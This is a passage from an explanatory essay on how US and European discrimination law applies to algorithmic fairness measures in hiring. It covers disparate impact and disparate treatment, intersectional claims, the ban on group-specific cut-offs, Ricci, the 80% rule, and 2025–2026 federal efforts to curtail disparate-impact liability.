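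The advice to withhold or withdraw harmful systems is harder to enforce. Mirsch and colleagues advise institutions to consider doing so when the likely harm comes mainly from social conditions that the system cannot remedy. This applies to many decisions about loans, jobs and court cases, and refusing to use software in all of them would return the decisions to people who may be no fairer. An institution can always conclude that its own system is worth keeping unless it states beforehand how much harm would make it stop and compares the software with the decisions it would replace.

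## What does discrimination law require?

An institution can excuse itself for failing a fairness test it set, but not for breaking discrimination law. US law doesn't require equal outcomes between groups, and for employment tests it forbids the most direct way of producing them. It does require many employers to justify criteria that produce unequal outcomes, although the federal government is now trying to weaken that duty.

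### Combinations of attributes in US courts

Title VII (in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code) forbids an employer to reject or dismiss "any individual" because of that person's "race, color, religion, sex, or national origin." The wording does not limit a worker to one attribute at a time. If an employer hires white women and Black men but turns away Black women, a rejected Black woman would have got the job had she been either white or a man. A 1991 amendment also helps workers by requiring them to show only that a protected attribute was a motivating factor, even if other factors also played a part.

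The statute therefore did not require the judge in *DeGraffenreid* to refuse to combine race and sex, and other courts did combine them. In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), which reached the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, a former employee said she had missed promotion because of her race and sex. *Lam v. University of Hawai'i* (1994), which reached another federal appeals court, arose from a law school's search for a director of its Pacific Asian Legal Studies programme. About 100 people applied, and the appointments committee drew up a list of ten, including Lam. Five of the ten were women.

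That last figure suggests that the committee was open to hiring a woman, but it doesn't show how the committee regarded women of Lam's race. According to *Lam's Legacy*, a note in the *California Law Review*, the appeals court explicitly adopted an intersectional approach and found that the trial court had "bisected" Lam's identity. Courts evidently find it easier to recognise a claim by Asian or Black women than to agree on how they can prove it. The note sorts later decisions by how much intersectionality judges allowed and how they treated the evidence for it, and says reform is still needed.

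The federal guidelines that contain the 80% rule refer to adverse impact on "any race, sex, or ethnic group", wording that doesn't mention combinations of these groups. An employer could therefore pass separate checks on race and sex while disadvantaging Black women, as one of the invented banks did.

Some combinations of protected traits also fall under more than one statute. Title VII does not cover age, which has its own law, so a Black woman over 60 who thinks an employer rejected her because of her race, sex and age has to rely on two statutes. Differential fairness can use a single ε for all three traits, but a court may have to consider age separately from race and sex.

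### Combinations in European law

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists 17 protected attributes. Wolters calculates in *Beyond Silos* (2024) that these make 131,036 combinations of two to 15 attributes. He doubts that more than three or four attributes would matter in any one case, but that still leaves 3,196 combinations of two to four.

EU legislation has generally treated each attribute separately. The best-known result is *Parris v. Trinity College Dublin* (2016), in which a pension scheme refused a survivor's pension to a member's same-sex partner because the couple had registered their partnership after the member reached an age limit. The EU's Court of Justice found no discrimination. Critics thought it had failed to consider age and sexual orientation together. A gay man who passed the age limit before the law let same-sex couples register could never have met the condition,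 whereas a straight man of his age or a younger gay man could have.

The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, came closer to an intersectional approach in *B.S. v. Spain*. A woman of Nigerian origin who worked as a prostitute said that the authorities had racially abused her. The court did not need to compare rates across groups to find that Spanish judges had failed to investigate properly and had not considered her particular vulnerability as an African woman doing that work.

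The European Parliament passed a resolution on intersectional discrimination in July 2022, and a November 2023 report noted that the Council, which represents national governments, had not acted. Wolters nevertheless says differential fairness "aligns closely" with EU discrimination law. This seems too generous, since the measure compares every combined group and, by his own account, the legislation mostly does not.

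### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one group more than others, without adequate justification. The Supreme Court established disparate impact in *Griggs*, the case about the high-school diploma requirement, where the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress added disparate impact to Title VII in 1991.

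A disparate-impact case has three stages, and the burden of proof moves between the parties:

1. The worker must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity."
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

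At the first stage, plaintiffs must do more than show that a workforce is unbalanced. In *Wards Cove* (1989), an Alaskan salmon company had mostly nonwhite workers in its cannery and mostly white workers in its other jobs. The Supreme Court held that the workers had to identify which hiring practice caused the difference. The statute relaxes this requirement where the parts of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, which could matter a great deal for software that turns hundreds of inputs into one score.

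*Wards Cove* had also left workers with the burden of persuading the court at the second stage. Congress reversed this in 1991, so an employer must now prove its justification.

The first stage tests for unequal outcomes, much as a parity audit does. The second is consistent with the case for single thresholds, because an employer may keep a large gap if it comes from a sound measure of who can do the job. At the third, a worker can challenge a bad measure by proposing a better one. If an employer's software had a flaw like that of the health tool that predicted costs instead of illness, the worker could propose the better target as the alternative.

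### Different cut-offs for different groups

Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment tests, "use different cutoff scores for" groups or otherwise alter test results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In the hiring example, where two groups averaged 10 and 12, the cut-offs of 9.69 and 11.69 that equalised hiring would be illegal if the groups were racial. So would the compromise cut-offs of 10.15 and 11.15, and adding two points to every score in the lower-scoring group to make up for past disadvantage.

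The National Academies Press' *Issues in Equity and Law* describes how, before the ban, the Department of Labor and the Department of Justice came to opposite conclusions about within-group score adjustment. This method ranks people against members of their own group, so a score of 10 in one group and a score of 12 in the other would both count as average if those were the groups' averages.

The ban rules out corrections that the argument for a single threshold would allow. Corbett-Davies and Goel would want a court to allow for the way COMPAS overstates women's risk compared with men's. But if an employment test similarly understated how well women would do the job, the employer could not add points to their scores, even to make them accurate. It would have to repair or replace the test for everyone. The law thus requires equal cut-offs on the recorded score, which can hold one group to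 a higher standard of actual merit. Multicalibration could be barred for the same reason if it corrected applicants' scores by race or sex.

The ban covers "employment related tests", but the provision doesn't specify whether these include scores that software gives to résumés. The ban doesn't apply to loans, which have their own discrimination statutes. It is also unclear whether the ban applies when engineers use racial data only in training, as Foulds and colleagues do when they penalise a high ε, and the finished program applies the same formula to everybody.

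### Throwing out the results

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court considered an exam that the fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, used to choose whom to promote. White firefighters did better on it than others, and the department discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Court held that this was itself disparate treatment. An employer may take such a step only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case, and New Haven didn't have one.

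So a gap in results does not by itself justify discarding them. The employer also needs good evidence that its test is hard to defend or that it overlooked a better one. The Court left open whether discarding results would be constitutional even with that evidence.

The hiring example shows how the doctrines conflict. Suppose the groups are racial, each has 1,000 applicants, and the employer wants to hire 1,242 people.

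| What the employer does | Hired from each group | Disparate impact | Disparate treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses one cut-off of 10.5 | 31% and 93% | Must justify the test | No double standard |
| Uses cut-offs of 9.69 and 11.69 | 62% and 62% | No gap to justify | Illegal since 1991 |
| Uses one cut-off of 9.16, then a lottery | 55% and 69% | Just meets the 80% rule | Same rule for all, but the motive may be open to attack |
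| Discards the results after seeing them | Nobody | No hiring gap | Illegal without strong evidence (*Ricci*) |

The second row has an ε of zero and is the most plainly illegal. The lottery is probably the most interesting option, since it narrows the gap without giving anyone a different cut-off. But with it, the employer would reject some people who scored 13 and hire some who scored 9.2.

The lottery's legality may depend on why the employer chose it. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), argues that even a neutral rule is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. On that view, the lottery would be unlawful if the employer adopted it to meet the 80% rule, and training a program to lower ε across racial groups would be risky for the same reason.

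### The college admissions ruling

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against racial preferences in college admissions. Three parts of its reasoning, as the Office of Legal Counsel reports them, are relevant to the argument for parity.

Racial classifications need a logical end point. A college that adopted zero ε as a permanent target would not have one.

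They also need a more specific reason than discrimination in society at large. The Court accepted the aim of remedying "specific, identified instances of past discrimination" that broke the law. Structural oppression rarely fits that description, because it can seldom be traced to one identifiable act and much of it was legal at the time. The ruling is easier to reconcile with a remedy for conduct like General Motors' refusal to hire Black women, where one employer caused an identifiable loss.

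The Court also criticised racial categories such as "Asian" and "Hispanic" as arbitrary or too broad. Intersectional researchers make a similar criticism, but they want finer categories, whereas the Court treated the crudeness of the categories as a reason against using race at all.

The ruling was about colleges, and how far it applies to private employment is unsettled. Supreme Court decisions from 1979 and 1987 allow employers to adopt voluntary affirmative action plans in limited circumstances. The Office of Legal Counsel suggests that later cases have weakened these decisions, but the Court has not overruled them.

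### The attempt to end disparate-impact liability

In April 2025, President Trump's executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025) made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible." It told all agencies to give such cases low priority and to review pending ones, including those about lending and housing. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so the three stages remain in Title VII and workers can still sue, but they can expect less help from the government.

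The Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for organisations that receive federal money in December 2025. The Education Department dropped its own disparate-impact rule in July 2026, as ABC News reported in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also said it will not bring disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

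The most ambitious step is the opinion that the Office of Legal Counsel gave the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, on June 9, 2026. It argues that fear of liability pushes employers towards racial quotas, and that Title VII is constitutional only if disparate impact serves as a way of detecting likely intentional discrimination. It would therefore make each stage harder for workers:

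| Stage | The statute | The 2026 opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The worker shows that a particular practice causes the impact | The worker must rule out outside factors, from the first court filing onwards |
| Justification | The employer shows job-relatedness and business necessity | Tests, background checks and similar criteria are presumed job-related, and only arbitrary ones fail |
| Alternative | The worker shows an alternative that the employer refuses to adopt | It must be equally effective, and if its cost or effectiveness is debatable the worker loses |

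The worry about quotas is serious, and the Supreme Court has raised it more than once. In a 2015 housing case, it warned of constitutional problems if statistics alone could create liability. But the second row is hard to reconcile with the statute's text. Congress amended the law in 1991 to make employers prove their justification, and presuming the justification returns most of that burden to the worker. The opinion lists high-school graduation among the criteria it would presume to be job-related, even though *Griggs* struck down a diploma requirement.

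Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* summarises a published reply by former leaders of the agencies. They object that the opinion relies on Justice Antonin Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and ignores how the majority reconciled the two doctrines. The opinion guides federal agencies, but courts can reject it. Until they rule, an employer could satisfy the Justice Department and still lose a lawsuit brought by one of its own workers.

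### Where the 80% rule stands

The 80% rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted together in 1978. Title VII itself sets no figure for how large a disparity must be. The Office of Legal Counsel noted in June 2026 that the guidelines were "still in effect", though it called them unconstitutional. It mainly criticized their requirements for employers whose tests have an adverse impact, such as the 34 items that one kind of validation study must document, and didn't discuss the 80% figure.

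The federal government's personnel office, OPM, has since removed the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations but kept the requirement that selection methods be job-related. The EEOC, the main agency behind the Guidelines, plans to withdraw its part too. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, and the National Law Review reported that final action was officially scheduled for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. On that schedule, the EEOC's part is still formally in place in December 2026. The EEOC says other agencies could continue to apply the Guidelines.

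Without the four-fifths rule, a large disparity would still carry legal risk, but employers and workers would have no agreed rule of thumb for when a gap deserves attention. An employer using ε = 0.223 as a target could no longer cite EEOC guidance for that figure. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the basic legal question for any screening device, including AI, is still whether it measures what the job requires.

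### What the law takes from each principle

US employment law is closer to the infra-marginality principle on the choice of threshold. Title VII does not require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance, and it prohibits separate cut-offs for different groups. It also protects genuine seniority systems unless the employer intends to discriminate, which makes layoffs like those at General Motors hard to challenge.

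The law shares the intersectional view that a neutral rule can be unfair and that the employer should have to defend it. But an employer can defend a test by showing that it predicts job performance, without explaining why one group scores lower. The question of whether oppression caused the difference, which is central to the intersectional argument, therefore hardly arises.

The EEOC's guidelines on affirmative action were the nearest that federal employment rules came to the case for correcting structural oppression. In them, the EEOC told employers to consider circumstances that might result from discrimination "by other persons or institutions", and allowed them to respond with goals and timetables. The EEOC has now rescinded the guidelines. AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission* points out that this does not make voluntary plans illegal, but that employers can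 no longer rely on the guidelines for protection.

The law also protects everyone symmetrically. In *Ames* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of a majority need no extra evidence to bring a disparate-treatment claim. Kong's approach, unlike ε, is not symmetrical, and a philosophy programme that admitted all three Black women because of their race would now face serious legal difficulty.

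State law may give workers more protection, though the 2025 order told the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact. For now, an employer can calculate ε for every combination of race and sex without changing anyone's score. The legal risk begins when the employer acts on the result, and the risk is lowest when the employer replaces a poor measure with a better one for all applicants.
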